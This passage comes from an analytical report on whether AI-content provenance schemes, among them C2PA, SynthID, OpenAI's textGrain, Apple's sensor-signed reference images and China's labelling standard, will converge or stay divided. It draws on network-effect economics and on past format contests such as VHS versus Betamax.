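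With an open watermark, any company can run the encoder and detector itself instead of depending on Google, and outside researchers can test both. But a public encoder also lets a forger put the mark on a real photograph. A company can reduce that risk by training a private version, but then other companies' detectors won't read its mark unless it shares the decoder, so open code alone does not produce a common watermark.

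Commercial vendors such as Digimarc, Imatag and Steg.AI sell watermarking to customers such as publishers and brands. A photo agency that wants to trace its own pictures needs only its own detector, so these companies can do well even if SynthID becomes the default among AI generators. They have far less reach than Google in browsers and search, which matters much more for a mark meant for the general public.

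Competition is stronger in text, where several companies introduced watermarks after EU marking rules took effect in August 2026. Anthropic announced that month that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, with older models to follow. It chose to mark text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It also promised a detection service for developers.

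OpenAI built textGrain itself. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 5 October, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI began with a smaller rollout than Anthropic's. Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU were to receive marked text over the following weeks, and API customers anywhere could switch the watermark on for certain models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector. OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

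OpenAI reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). But OpenAI did not publish the figures, so the claim isn't good evidence that textGrain is better. OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let other companies choose between two free methods from two of the largest AI companies.

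### Who holds the keys and runs the detector

A shared watermarking method helps the public only if a detector can read every company's marks. SynthID does not provide such a detector for text. Google DeepMind explains in its code notes that each configuration of SynthID-Text produces its own watermark, and that the keys are the most important part of the configuration. Anthropic uses its own key and warns that its detector can't recognise another company's text, even if that text is watermarked. Google's detector could detect Claude's watermark only if Anthropic shared its key or gave Google some other way to run the check.

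Separate keys make sense for security, because someone who stole a shared key could forge every company's mark, and every company would have to replace the key. But separate keys also remove most of the network effect. Google's detector did not become more useful to readers when Anthropic adopted SynthID-Text. Google's public detector does not check text at all.

The arrangement for images is less clear. Google's website recognises marks from all four companies, while OpenAI says its own checker looks for SynthID marks "originating from OpenAI", so the marks must differ in some way that software can read. The partners may all use the same encoder with different payloads, which would fit the paper's description of payloads that can serve different deployments. Or each partner may have its own version of the encoder, with Google running several detectors behind one website. Neither company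 has said which.

If partners share a common encoder, a leak at one could let forgers imitate the others' marks. Giving each partner a separate version would contain the damage, but each extra detector adds another chance of a false positive. Four detectors with a false positive rate of 0.1% each could together wrongly flag up to 0.4% of unmarked images. Either way, users upload a file only once, and Google checks it for every partner's mark.

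That convenience makes everyone dependent on Google. Rijo reports that the public website has daily limits, bans bulk checking by software, and keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. A journalist can check a few suspicious pictures within those rules, but a social network that wants to scan every upload needs an agreement with Google or access to its detection service for business customers. With C2PA, the network could run its own checking tool.

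Some of these restrictions serve security, because unlimited checks would make oracle attacks easier. But the restrictions also give Google power over competitors and platforms. The public announcements omit what partners pay, how long their agreements last, and whether Google could withdraw access to the encoder or detector. A large company might accept that uncertainty for a watermark it can add quickly, but hesitate to rely on SynthID for legal compliance. Independent detectors, or a binding promise of continued access, would make SynthID a safer choice for rivals.

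In 2026, OpenAI adopted SynthID for images and audio but built its own system for text, although SynthID-Text was free and already in use at Google. For images and audio, Google runs a public detector that works across several companies. Technical performance may explain part of the difference, but OpenAI also had less to gain from Google's text method because each company would hold its own key. These choices suggest that SynthID's best chance of becoming the default is in images and audio from large AI companies. Even there, in October it did not cover Meta, the image generator Midjourney, TikTok's owner ByteDance, or open models whose users choose not to add a mark.

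## The view that provenance will stay divided

Provenance could stay divided even if C2PA and SynthID are both widely adopted, because some of the largest players want guarantees that neither scheme offers. Apple wants to prove what a camera sensor recorded without revealing whose camera it was. The Chinese government wants viewers to see at once that content is AI-generated, and wants each file to identify the company responsible. Some people who run image generators on their own computers want no mark at all.

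Apple and China can also maintain separate schemes without much outside help. Apple designs the sensor, the phone, the operating system and the photo viewer, so it doesn't have to persuade another company to join. China can order AI companies and social networks to comply. Neither loses much by having its own scheme. Few people will refuse to buy an iPhone because an Android phone can't check its photographs, and China's labels work on Chinese platforms whether or not foreign software reads them.

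### From the sensor to the reference image

Apple's scheme produces a second copy of a photograph, the reference image, which shows what the sensor recorded before any editing. Apple (2026) published the design on 15 September. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, adds details, drawing partly on a briefing from the company. Gregory comes from the human rights group WITNESS and worked on C2PA's guiding principles. The process has six steps:

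1. On the factory line, each camera sensor generates its own pair of keys. The secret key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies the public one.
2. When the user chooses Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state that stops its own firmware from altering the pixels. It signs the raw readings before the rest of the phone receives them.
3. The phone's security chip signs details that come from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom. A factory record shows that the chip and the sensor belong to the same phone.
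4. The phone adds timestamps from Apple's servers and stores the whole bundle, which Apple calls a secure digital negative.
5. If the user decides to "develop" the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see the data. The servers check the signatures and turn the raw readings into a viewable picture.
6. Apple's signing service signs the result. Every reference image gets the same Apple signature, whichever phone took it.

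Signing at the sensor closes a gap that Apple found in earlier systems, which sign a picture only after the camera's software has finished processing it. Malicious software could swap the pixels before that point and still get a valid signature. But the sensor's raw readings need processing before anyone can view the picture. Each point on a typical sensor records only one colour, so software has to estimate the other two, then adjust the brightness and compress the file. Apple moved that work to its servers because a hacked phone can't interfere with it there, and outside experts can inspect the software the servers run.

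The timestamps give a window for when the sensor took the picture. The phone fetches a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this token together with the pixels, so the signature can't be older than the token. After the shot, the phone requests a second timestamp, which sets the latest possible time:

time of the last token before the shot ≤ capture time ≤ time of the second timestamp

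If the phone fetched a token at 14:00, took a photograph at 14:08 and received the second timestamp at 14:09, the window would be nine minutes. If it lost its connection just after 14:00 and got it back at 18:00, the window would be four hours. A photographer in a war zone with no signal can still use the feature, but the proof of timing is less precise.

*Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple explaining that it can later withdraw its approval of a single photograph or of everything from one sensor. Each reference image has an identification number, and Apple keeps a private record linking each number to a sensor. According to Gregory, an AI model also checks whether the raw data has the physical traits expected of Apple's sensors. If a series of pictures from one camera drifts too far from those traits, Apple can revoke the whole series. Apple keeps the model's workings secret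 to make it harder to fool, so outsiders can't measure how often it is wrong.

Revocation lets Apple recover from an attack, which most watermarks don't allow, but attackers could also misuse it. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026) worried that someone could deliberately compromise a journalist's phone so that Apple would revoke the journalist's real evidence. Apple's ability to revoke single photographs should limit the damage, provided it can work out which ones were taken before the attack.

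The privacy protection also has limits. Outsiders can't tell whether two reference images came from the same phone, but Apple's private record links photographs to sensors. The photographer's anonymity therefore depends on Apple keeping that record private, including from courts and governments that might demand it. Another reader of Schneier's post quoted Apple's support advice that a Reference mode photo shared before development may reveal the phone's serial number and may include the full frame, even if the photographer had zoomed in. A source who sends the undeveloped file to a newspaper could therefore reveal which phone they used or parts of the scene they meant to leave out.

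### Apple's criticisms of C2PA

Apple argues that systems based on C2PA attach metadata after capture and certify only the edits from that point on. An attacker who compromises any program in the chain can insert false statements that the viewer has no way to notice. In its design post, Apple also criticises earlier systems for taking the time from the phone's operating system, and warns that C2PA can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a public identity.

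The point about the editing chain is strong, since each edit adds another company the reader has to trust. Apple avoids this by not certifying edits. The user keeps an ordinary photo, which anyone can edit, and a fixed reference image to compare it with. If someone erases a person from the photo, that person is still visible in the reference image. But comparing the two by eye doesn't show who made an edit or with what software, which is much of what a C2PA manifest is for. Apple's method also doesn't help with a poster assembled from ten pictures, or with an image that didn't come from a camera.

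Gregory contributes to C2PA but agrees with much of Apple's case. He calls its capture method the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality, and praises it for separating trust in the image from the photographer's identity. Dave Sanford, commenting on Schneier's post, replied that Apple could apparently have done all this with C2PA, an open standard, and that other companies' tools could then have read the result.

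Sanford seems to be right about the format. C2PA allows a camera to sign before processing ends, and it lets companies add their own types of statement, which could hold Apple's earliest possible capture time. It also doesn't require a public identity. Google explained in 2025 that the Pixel 10 signs each photograph with a key and certificate that it uses only once, so that nobody can link two pictures through their signatures. Apple's criticisms on privacy and timing therefore apply to some C2PA products more than to the standard itself. The split looks more like a choice than a technical necessity, and Apple could reverse it by packaging its reference images in C2PA manifests.

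Apple's design may also share capture signing's weakness against a photograph of a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this problem, and Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its fraud check looks for such photographs.

### Who can take and check these images

Only the iPhone 18 Pro models have the sensor the feature needs, so coverage will start very small and grow only as people replace their phones, unless Apple brings the sensor to cheaper models. In August, while the feature was still in testing, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a 'This Is Real' Button in iOS 27* wrongly suggested that roughly 1.5 billion iPhones would gain it.

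The launch restrictions were stricter in China than in the EU. Apple kept the whole feature out of China, citing regulatory requirements it didn't name. People in the EU could develop and view reference images but not capture them, and Apple gave no specific reason for that restriction.

Apple provides software that lets other companies' apps display reference images on iPhones, iPads and Macs, so the scheme is not limited to Apple's Photos. A photo agency, for example, could build this into its own Mac app. 9to5Mac reported, based on the test version, that Apple devices can check locally whether a shared image is still valid, without telling Apple which picture the user is viewing. Apple's announcement did not include an equivalent for Windows, Android or ordinary websites. Gregory writes that Apple has promised third-party viewers.

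Until those arrive, a newsroom that receives pictures from many kinds of phone needs a Mac for Apple's images and a C2PA tool for the rest. This is a nuisance for newsrooms, but it matters much more for the public, because someone scrolling through social media on an Android phone won't switch devices to check a photograph.

### China's labelling rules

China's rules deal with the opposite claim, that AI made something. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. The rules cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and combine a label that people can see or hear with a hidden record in the file's metadata.

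The standard requires a label's wording to mention AI and say that the content was generated or synthesised. On an image, the label goes at an edge or in a corner, and its characters must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, or at least 54 pixels on a picture 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. A video needs a label at the start that stays on screen for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

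The metadata record has a fixed set of fields. In simplified form, with descriptions in place of real values, it looks like this:

```
AIGC
  Label:              1 = AI-generated, 2 = possibly, 3 = suspected
  ContentProducer:    code of the company whose AI made the content
  ProduceID:          that company's number for this item
  ReservedCode1:      security data chosen by the producer
  ContentPropagator:  code of the platform that distributed it
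  PropagateID:        that platform's number for this item
  ReservedCode2:      security data chosen by the platform
```

Chinese platforms have to read this record when a user uploads something, and then tell viewers what they found. They also have to give uploaders a way to declare AI content.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| An AI record in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
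| No record, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible AI label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

This is a much heavier duty than any C2PA places on its members, who can strip every manifest and remain in the coalition. But the duty in the last row of the table pushes platforms towards forensic detection, which produces false positives, so a real photograph could be marked as suspected AI.

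A user can ask an AI company for a copy without the visible label, and the company may supply it after setting out the user's responsibilities in an agreement. The company must then keep a log of the request for at least six months. The hidden record must stay in the file. The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering or forging labels.

That prohibition partly substitutes for the cryptography that C2PA uses. The basic Chinese record is unsigned, so anyone with a metadata editor can remove it or write a false one. The reserved fields can hold a signature or a hash, but each company chooses its own method, and outsiders have no common way to check it. The measures encourage but don't require watermarks. The Chinese record is therefore about as easy to lose as a C2PA manifest and much easier to forge.

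A single file can contain both C2PA and Chinese-standard metadata, because C2PA stores its manifest separately. But if a platform adds its own code to a signed picture, it breaks C2PA's hard binding, because the hash covers the rest of the file, including other metadata. The platform would then have to sign a new manifest recording the change. A company that wants to support both standards can do this, but a platform that follows only the Chinese standard will unintentionally damage C2PA records.

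Companies began to comply quickly. By the start date, WeChat, Weibo, Douyin (ByteDance's video app for China) and the social network Xiaohongshu had announced labelling features, and the AI company DeepSeek had told users that it was marking its output. The regulator had already begun a campaign against AI misuse in April 2025, and in the first phase it reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing more than 960,000 items of content. Missing labels were one of several targets, and the share of cases involving them is unknown. In February 2026 the regulator announced penalties against thousands of accounts specifically for posting AI-made content without labels.

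These figures are good evidence that the government enforces the rules, but poor evidence of how many AI-generated posts carry a label. A large number of removals could come from strict policing of a few violations or light policing of many. Independent researchers could learn much more by uploading known AI content and counting the labels.

### Generators that add no mark

Open-weight models are the hardest case for every scheme because anyone can download the trained network and run it without further contact with the developer. Hardware is no longer much of a barrier. FLUX 3 Image Klein, which Black Forest Labs released in October 2026, runs on consumer graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026).

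A developer can include a watermark in the software that accompanies an openly released model, but can't make people use it. The sample code for the original Stable Diffusion in 2022 added an invisible watermark, which users could avoid by deleting a line of code. In 2023, researchers at Meta tried a sturdier approach called Stable Signature, which trains the mark into the part of the network that produces the final pixels. Yuepeng Hu and colleagues showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) that a modest amount of further training could remove the mark while keeping the pictures' quality. Most casual users wouldn't do this, but someone who did could share the altered model, and everyone who downloaded it would get unmarked pictures with no extra effort.

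Some commercial generators also don't use the main schemes. Midjourney said in 2023 that it would identify its pictures with an unsigned metadata field from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Smaller services often run someone else's open model under their own brand, and their output carries a mark only if they kept the marking step.

Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig published the best-known count in *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice and Implications under the New EU AI Act* (2025). They examined 50 of the most widely used image generators and found that 38% added adequate machine-readable marking to their output and 18% added a visible label. The 38% figure is still cited, for example in EA Crux Project's *Content Authentication & Provenance*, but it describes the market in early 2025. Since then, China's rules and the EU's marking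 duty have taken effect, and OpenAI has added a watermark to its images.

The audit also counts a generator with a hundred million users the same as one with a hundred thousand. To find the share of new images that start out marked, one would weight each generator by its output:

coverage at creation = Σ (generator's share of all images × share of its images that it marks)

If the 19 generators with adequate marks added them to every image they made, coverage would equal their share of the 50 services' images, whether that was 20% or 90%. Their share is probably closer to 90% among commercial services, since the biggest companies are the most likely to add marks. Nobody has a reliable count of the images people make on their own computers, so coverage across all generators is much more uncertain.

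Newer evidence is narrower. All four video vendors in the November 2026 audit attached C2PA manifests, but large companies that sell access to businesses are much more likely to adopt a standard than the makers of 50 popular image tools. Repeating the 2025 audit, with tools weighted by output, would resolve much of the question.

### Where the schemes already overlap

Apple's behaviour doesn't fit neatly with a permanent split, because the company has chosen a rival's technology, Google's SynthID, for AI-generated pictures. In 2024 it relied on its own metadata tag for AI-edited photos and limited Image Playground, its image generator, to styles that nobody would mistake for a photograph (9to5Mac). By September 2026 Image Playground could make photorealistic pictures, which made a durable mark more important. Apple added support for SynthID in iOS 27.2, released on 26 October, according to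 DoNews' *苹果 iOS 27.2 更新照片应用*.

Apple narrowed its promises about the watermark. In June it announced that photos adjusted with its AI tools would include the watermark automatically. The September announcement covered "most edited images", depending on the edits. The released version marks every picture from Image Playground and photos that a user extends or reframes with AI, but not small retouches made with the Clean Up tool (WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026)).

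Apple writes SynthID marks, but its Photos app cannot yet read them, and Apple's support page sends users to Google's website to check, according to IT之家's *肉眼不可见：苹果iOS 27.2新增隐形水印，AI生图/修图均有迹可查* (2026), a Chinese technology report. If Apple added a reader to Photos, hundreds of millions of people could check a picture without leaving the app, and SynthID's lead would grow considerably. WinFuture reports that Apple also adds C2PA's Content Credentials to AI images, but Apple's announcement mentions only "image metadata", so this needs better confirmation.

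Apple found it cheaper to join an AI-marking scheme that already had a detector than to build its own. For photographs, however, it had a sensor no competitor could match and a privacy promise it could advertise. This suggests that standards will stay divided longest where a company's own hardware gives it a selling point, and will converge sooner for marks that are useful only if everyone checks for them.

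TikTok's seat on C2PA's steering committee is limited evidence that the standards will converge. ByteDance can support C2PA abroad through TikTok and still follow GB 45438-2025 at home through Douyin, because the two apps serve different markets with different laws. ByteDance's BytePlus videos already carry C2PA manifests, but the certificates come from issuers that are not on C2PA's trust list. Stronger evidence would be the Chinese government accepting a C2PA signature in one of GB 45438-2025's reserved fields, or C2PA adding Chinese certificate issuers to its trust list. Either step would let one tool check a file's signer in both markets.

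## Whether signing and watermarking schemes compete or combine

A new picture from ChatGPT carries both a C2PA manifest and a SynthID watermark, so neither scheme has displaced the other there. Forecasts of a single winner usually assume a contest like the one between VHS and Betamax, which left nearly every household with the same kind of video recorder. Such a contest requires that the rivals do the same job, that supporting both is expensive, and that people benefit from choosing what others choose. If any of these conditions is missing, several schemes can last.

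### How a market tips

A network effect is the gain each user of a standard gets when others use it too. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. A telephone is directly more useful when more households have one. A computer buyer benefits indirectly when others buy the same model, because developers write more software for popular machines. Provenance schemes mostly have indirect effects. A photographer with a C2PA camera gains nothing directly when another photographer uses one, but more signed pictures give websites more reason to display credentials.

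In Katz and Shapiro's model, part of a product's value to a buyer is independent of other users, and the rest grows with the number of users the buyer expects. A simplified version shows how a market tips. Suppose schemes A and B do the same job and have stand-alone values rA and rB. Let x be A's share of adopters, and let b, the network weight, be the value of sharing a scheme with everyone else. Then:

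value of A = rA + b × x

value of B = rB + b × (1 − x)

A newcomer picks A when it is worth more than B, which happens when:

x > 1/2 + (rB − rA) / (2b)

If B is the better technology, with rA = 1, rB = 1.3 and b = 2, the threshold is 57.5%. When A has 60% of adopters, it is worth 2.2 to a newcomer and B is worth 2.1. The newcomer picks A, which raises A's share and makes it more attractive to the next newcomer. Past the tipping point, this process draws in nearly everyone who remains. Once A has the whole market, each adopter gets 3.0, although each would get 3.3 if they had all chosen B. No adopter gains by switching alone, because the first to switch would get only 1.3.

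An inferior scheme, A, can keep its lead over a better one, B, only if the network effect, b, is strong enough. With b at 0.5, A would need more than 80% of the market. With b at 0.3 or less, newcomers would choose B regardless of A's share.

Katz and Shapiro based the network part on the number of users people expect, so a scheme can win because people expect it to. A company that wants its watermark to win therefore has good reason to announce partners early, sometimes well before their products work with it. Katz and Shapiro also assumed that each extra user adds less value as the network grows, so the straight-line version above exaggerates the pull of the last few adopters.

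*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) added chance. Suppose half the newcomers prefer A by 0.3, half prefer B by 0.3, and they arrive in random order. Those who prefer A will pick it whenever its share is above 42.5%, and those who prefer B will pick A only when its share is above 57.5%. Between those thresholds, everyone picks their favourite, and A's share drifts depending on who arrives. If it drifts past either threshold, everyone starts choosing the leader. Chance matters most early on, because one choice among ten adopters moves the share by about ten percentage points, while one among a thousand barely moves it.

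Arthur concluded that the winning technology need not be the most efficient one, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it. An inefficient watermarking scheme could win by accident in this way because a few companies run the most popular image generators. OpenAI's decision to use SynthID, for example, moved a large part of the market at once.

An industry can also get stuck with an old standard when a better one is available. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that this can't happen if firms want the same thing and know everything about each other. If firms are unsure what the others will do, each may hold back for fear of switching alone, which Farrell and Saloner called "excess inertia". The camera makers and news publishers that PetaPixel found waiting for each other were in roughly this position, and the same problem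 has slowed some internet security protocols. C2PA's committees should help by giving companies somewhere to discuss their plans, though a company can join a committee without shipping anything.

### The cost of supporting both

So far, each adopter in the model has had to pick one scheme. Many can support both, which economists call multi-homing. If A has 80% of the market, its adopters already get 1.6 of the possible 2.0 in network value. Adding B brings them the rest:

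extra reach from adding B = b × (1 − x) = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4

A's adopters will add B if doing so costs less than 0.4. B's adopters would gain 1.6 by adding A, so they will add it at any cost below that. If the cost is between 0.4 and 1.6, only adopters of B, the smaller scheme, will support both. B can survive this way, but as a second mark that few people check.

These figures assume that B does nothing A can't do. If B also has a function of its own, worth d, an adopter of A will add it when:

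cost of adding B < b × (1 − x) + d

With d = 1, adding B at a cost of 0.9 is worthwhile even if nobody else uses it, so A's lead poses little threat to B.

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, describe signatures and watermarks as functional opposites, because a signature should break when someone alters the content and an AI watermark should survive. An AI company can still add both cheaply. Its software puts the watermark in an image's pixels, hashes the watermarked image, and then signs a manifest containing that hash. The watermark has to come first because adding it after signing would change the image, which would then no longer match the hash.

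Two watermarks are harder to combine in the same picture than a watermark and a signature, because both watermarks change the pixels. Young and colleagues warn that a file can hold only a limited number of watermarks before detection errors increase. SynthID therefore competes much more directly with Meta's PixelSeal than with C2PA.

Companies may also prefer to keep schemes incompatible. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when compatibility would make society better off, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. Google's behaviour partly fits this pattern. It has welcomed competitors into SynthID, which enlarges its own network, but its public detector covers their content only if they use SynthID.

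### Four format contests

Earlier contests between media and communication formats ended in different ways, although in each case companies had put incompatible products on sale.

| Contest | Launch | Market shares | Supporting both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax and VHS | 1975 and 1976 | Betamax had about 60% of recorder production in 1976, 40% in 1978 and 20% in 1984 | Nearly doubled the cost of a machine | VHS won, and Sony began selling VHS recorders in 1988 |
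| HD DVD and Blu-ray | Both 2006 | Blu-ray had about two-thirds of US high-definition disc sales in 2007 | Early dual players cost about $1,200 | Blu-ray won in February 2008 |
| DVD-R and DVD+R | 1997 and 2002 | Neither drove the other out | Added little to the cost of a drive | Both survived |
| x2 and K56flex modems | Both 1997 | Neither gained a decisive lead | Internet providers needed matching equipment for each | A common standard, V.90, replaced both in 1998 |

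Betamax lost despite an early share above the threshold in the worked example. In the model, a 60% lead fails only if the rival's stand-alone advantage exceeds 0.2 × b, or 0.4 when b is 2. VHS may have had an advantage that large, because its first machines could record for two hours, long enough for most films, while the first Betamax machines could record for only one. The early share was also a poor guide to the future, because few households owned a recorder in 1976. JVC, which developed VHS, had also recruited several other manufacturers, so buyers had reason to expect VHS to grow.

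People often cite this contest as a victory for inferior technology. IIASA, the research institute where Arthur worked on his theory, describes Beta as technologically better, but that depends on how much a viewer values picture quality relative to recording time. According to a FindLaw essay on path dependence, economists reserve "lock-in" for cases where a superior alternative exists, so one format's dominance alone doesn't prove it. Likewise, if SynthID wins, researchers would need to compare it with its rivals before calling the result a mistake.

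Blu-ray beat HD DVD because expectations changed suddenly. Blu-ray already had two-thirds of disc sales, but the contest continued until Warner Bros., a large studio that had released films in both formats, announced on 4 January 2008 that it would drop HD DVD. Toshiba, HD DVD's main backer, gave up on 19 February. Most households had to choose one format, because players that handled both cost more than twice the launch price of Toshiba's cheapest HD DVD player. If Meta or ByteDance adopted SynthID, that could have a similar effect on watermarks.

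Recordable DVDs avoided that outcome. The two formats used very similar discs and the same kind of laser, so one drive could handle both without much extra hardware. Sony released such a drive in late 2002, and within about two years most new drives worked with both formats, so buyers could ignore the difference. Similarly, a website that checks for several watermarks could let users ignore which one a file carries, provided that the watermarks' owners let the site run their detectors.

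In the contest over 56K modem formats, a modem reached its full speed only if the customer and the internet provider had matching equipment, though a mismatched pair could still connect at an older, slower speed. *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2004) found that providers were less likely to adopt a format if more of their competitors had chosen it, the opposite of what the industry had expected. The researchers suspect that providers' wish to stand out kept the market divided until an official body stepped in.

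That body was the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. *Coordination costs and standard setting* argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading for 56K modems, partly because the market and the agency's negotiations influenced each other. Companies were selling rival formats while negotiating a common one. Many owners could then move to V.90 with a software upgrade, so switching cost them little.

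In four famous cases, how hard it was to support both formats explains the results better than early market share does, though the sample is small and selective. Supporting both signatures and watermarks is easy, since one website can check both and one company can add both.

### The layered view

The companies most involved in signing and watermarking mostly describe them as layers that work together. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that metadata can carry more detail and a watermark can last longer, so the two together are more resilient than either alone. Google backs both in practice, and the EU's code of practice expects two layers of marking on most media.

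AI products don't always combine the two kinds of mark. OpenAI's help page lists both for images, but only SynthID for audio and only Content Credentials for PDFs. Anthropic attaches signed credentials to the image files that Claude produces and puts watermarks only in text. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that AI providers had converged on C2PA for images, audio and video, but that is too strong because OpenAI lists only SynthID for audio. The layered approach is most advanced in images, where Meta also uses both kinds of mark.

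Young and colleagues' report for Microsoft has the most detailed account of how the layers should work together. It assumes that a company generates an image on its own servers, then signs, watermarks and fingerprints it, and stores the manifest so that either soft binding can lead back to it. Grouped by the strongest evidence in each, the report's 60 combinations of results rank as follows:

| Strongest evidence the tool finds | Sets of results | Confidence |
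|---|---|---|
| An attached manifest whose hash matches the file | 16 | High |
| A watermark leading to a stored manifest whose hash matches | 4 | High |
| A watermark leading to a stored manifest whose hash does not match | 10 | Low |
| A fingerprint match only | 18 | Lowest |
| None of these | 12 | No conclusion |

These are counts of possibilities, so they don't mean a third of real files would reach high confidence. Young and colleagues expect most files to fall in the last row until C2PA becomes more common.

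In this ranking, a watermark that doesn't lead to a stored manifest adds almost nothing. Google's public SynthID detector roughly fits that description, since it reports that a mark is present without fetching a signed history. But Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, ranks the methods in its report by a test C2PA was built to pass: whether a file is an exact copy of something a known company signed. Someone who only wants to know whether AI was involved can learn a great deal from a reliable watermark, even after compression has changed the file's hash.

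The report recommends that developers of public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that they clearly separate any weaker ones they do show. Investigators would get access to the results not shown publicly. A social network that showed only high-confidence results would ignore a SynthID watermark in a screenshot, which is where the watermark is most useful. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations.

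Microsoft's procedure also has a gap, because a tool that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash stops without reading the watermark. None of the 60 sets covers a file whose attached manifest is valid but whose watermark leads to a different manifest.

### When valid marks contradict each other

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily someone can make a file with contradictory marks. The researchers generated 500 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL, watermarked them with PixelSeal, and signed two sets of copies. The manifests in one set disclosed that AI had created the images, while those in the other recorded only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the field for the type of source. The researchers read C2PA's specification as permitting that omission, so the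 trick doesn't require a stolen key or a forged signature.

The researchers tested versions of one image on the public Content Credentials checking site. With the honest manifest, the site reported that AI had generated the image. With the misleading one, it described the image as human-edited and didn't mention AI. The site's only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate issuer, because the team had made its own certificate. A misleading manifest signed with a trusted certificate wouldn't have triggered that warning.

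The proposed remedy is a tool that reads both marks and compares them. It flags a contradiction if the manifest is valid but doesn't disclose AI use, and more than 75% of the watermark's 256 bits match. This rule correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including copies compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The 75% cut-off left a wide margin on both sides, since unmarked images matched about half the bits on average and the worst of the altered images matched 90%.

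Real files would be harder to classify. The researchers controlled both marks, used only one watermark and didn't try to remove it. They also didn't include camera photographs with honest manifests, so the test doesn't measure how often the rule would wrongly flag a real photograph. Not every flagged file would be a fake, either. Someone might use an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a real photograph, lose the metadata in an upload, and later export the picture from an editor that signs only its own changes. The rule would classify the result as an "authenticated fake", although nearly all of it came from a camera.

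Nemecek and colleagues consider the obstacle organisational rather than technical. That is fair for PixelSeal, which any toolmaker can run, but a C2PA tool would need Google's cooperation to check for SynthID. They also suggest that C2PA could require editing software to look for watermarks before signing. This would prevent some misleading manifests from being created, but it would make every editing program dependent on the same detectors.

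OpenAI's checker already looks for both marks on its own images, but reports them separately. The sample response in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, shows a trusted C2PA manifest but no SynthID watermark. If the manifest's hash matches, nobody has altered the file since OpenAI signed it, so probably the detector missed the watermark or OpenAI never added one. Most users couldn't be expected to work that out. A tool that explained such conflicts would make the two schemes more useful together and give companies another reason to support both.

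### Where one scheme is likely to win

C2PA has probably already won the market for signed metadata, since another format would offer AI companies and makers of editing software almost no extra reach. Separate trust lists could still persist, because a checking tool can easily accept several. China's metadata labels can also continue alongside C2PA, because the law requires them.

Watermarks for images, audio and video are the most likely to tip further toward a single standard, because competing watermarks do the same job, are hard to combine in one file, and gain from a shared detector. Google's SynthID leads and is more likely than not to become the usual choice for large commercial generators outside China. Meta is the main obstacle, since it has its own capable watermarks and enough users to support a separate detector. If Google and Meta let the same websites run both detectors, both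 watermarks could survive, as the two recordable DVD formats did once drives supported both, rather than one displacing the other, as Blu-ray did HD DVD.

Text is much less likely to tip. Because each company keeps its own key, b is close to zero and developers choose mainly on stand-alone value. OpenAI says it built textGrain to get more control over the balance between detection and variety in the model's answers. Its tests across the EU's 24 official languages show why that control is useful. Before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for the languages with weaker results, the detector found it in 69.0% of Spanish samples but only 42.2% of Romanian ones, at a 1% false positive rate.

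Having a different text watermark for each company is less of a problem when the goal is to estimate how much of a collection is AI-generated. Susser and colleagues compare this use to testing wastewater for disease, which tracks an outbreak without diagnosing individuals. A publisher could run several companies' detectors on thousands of submissions and combine the totals, if it could get access to the detectors. Thickstun is among the outside researchers working with OpenAI on text watermarking. Susser and colleagues expect a mixture of public rules and private arrangements for AI content rather than a single comprehensive approach.

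Capture signing will probably stay split between C2PA and Apple for several years. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* describes laboratory markets in which tipping to one platform became less common only when each group's own reasons for preferring a platform substantially outweighed the other platform's higher quality. Few people care strongly about how their camera signs a file, but many care strongly about which phone they use, and the signing scheme comes with the phone. The pressure to converge will come from newsrooms and photo agencies, but they can manage with two schemes if the promised third-party viewers for Apple's images arrive.

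## How earlier authentication protocols spread or failed

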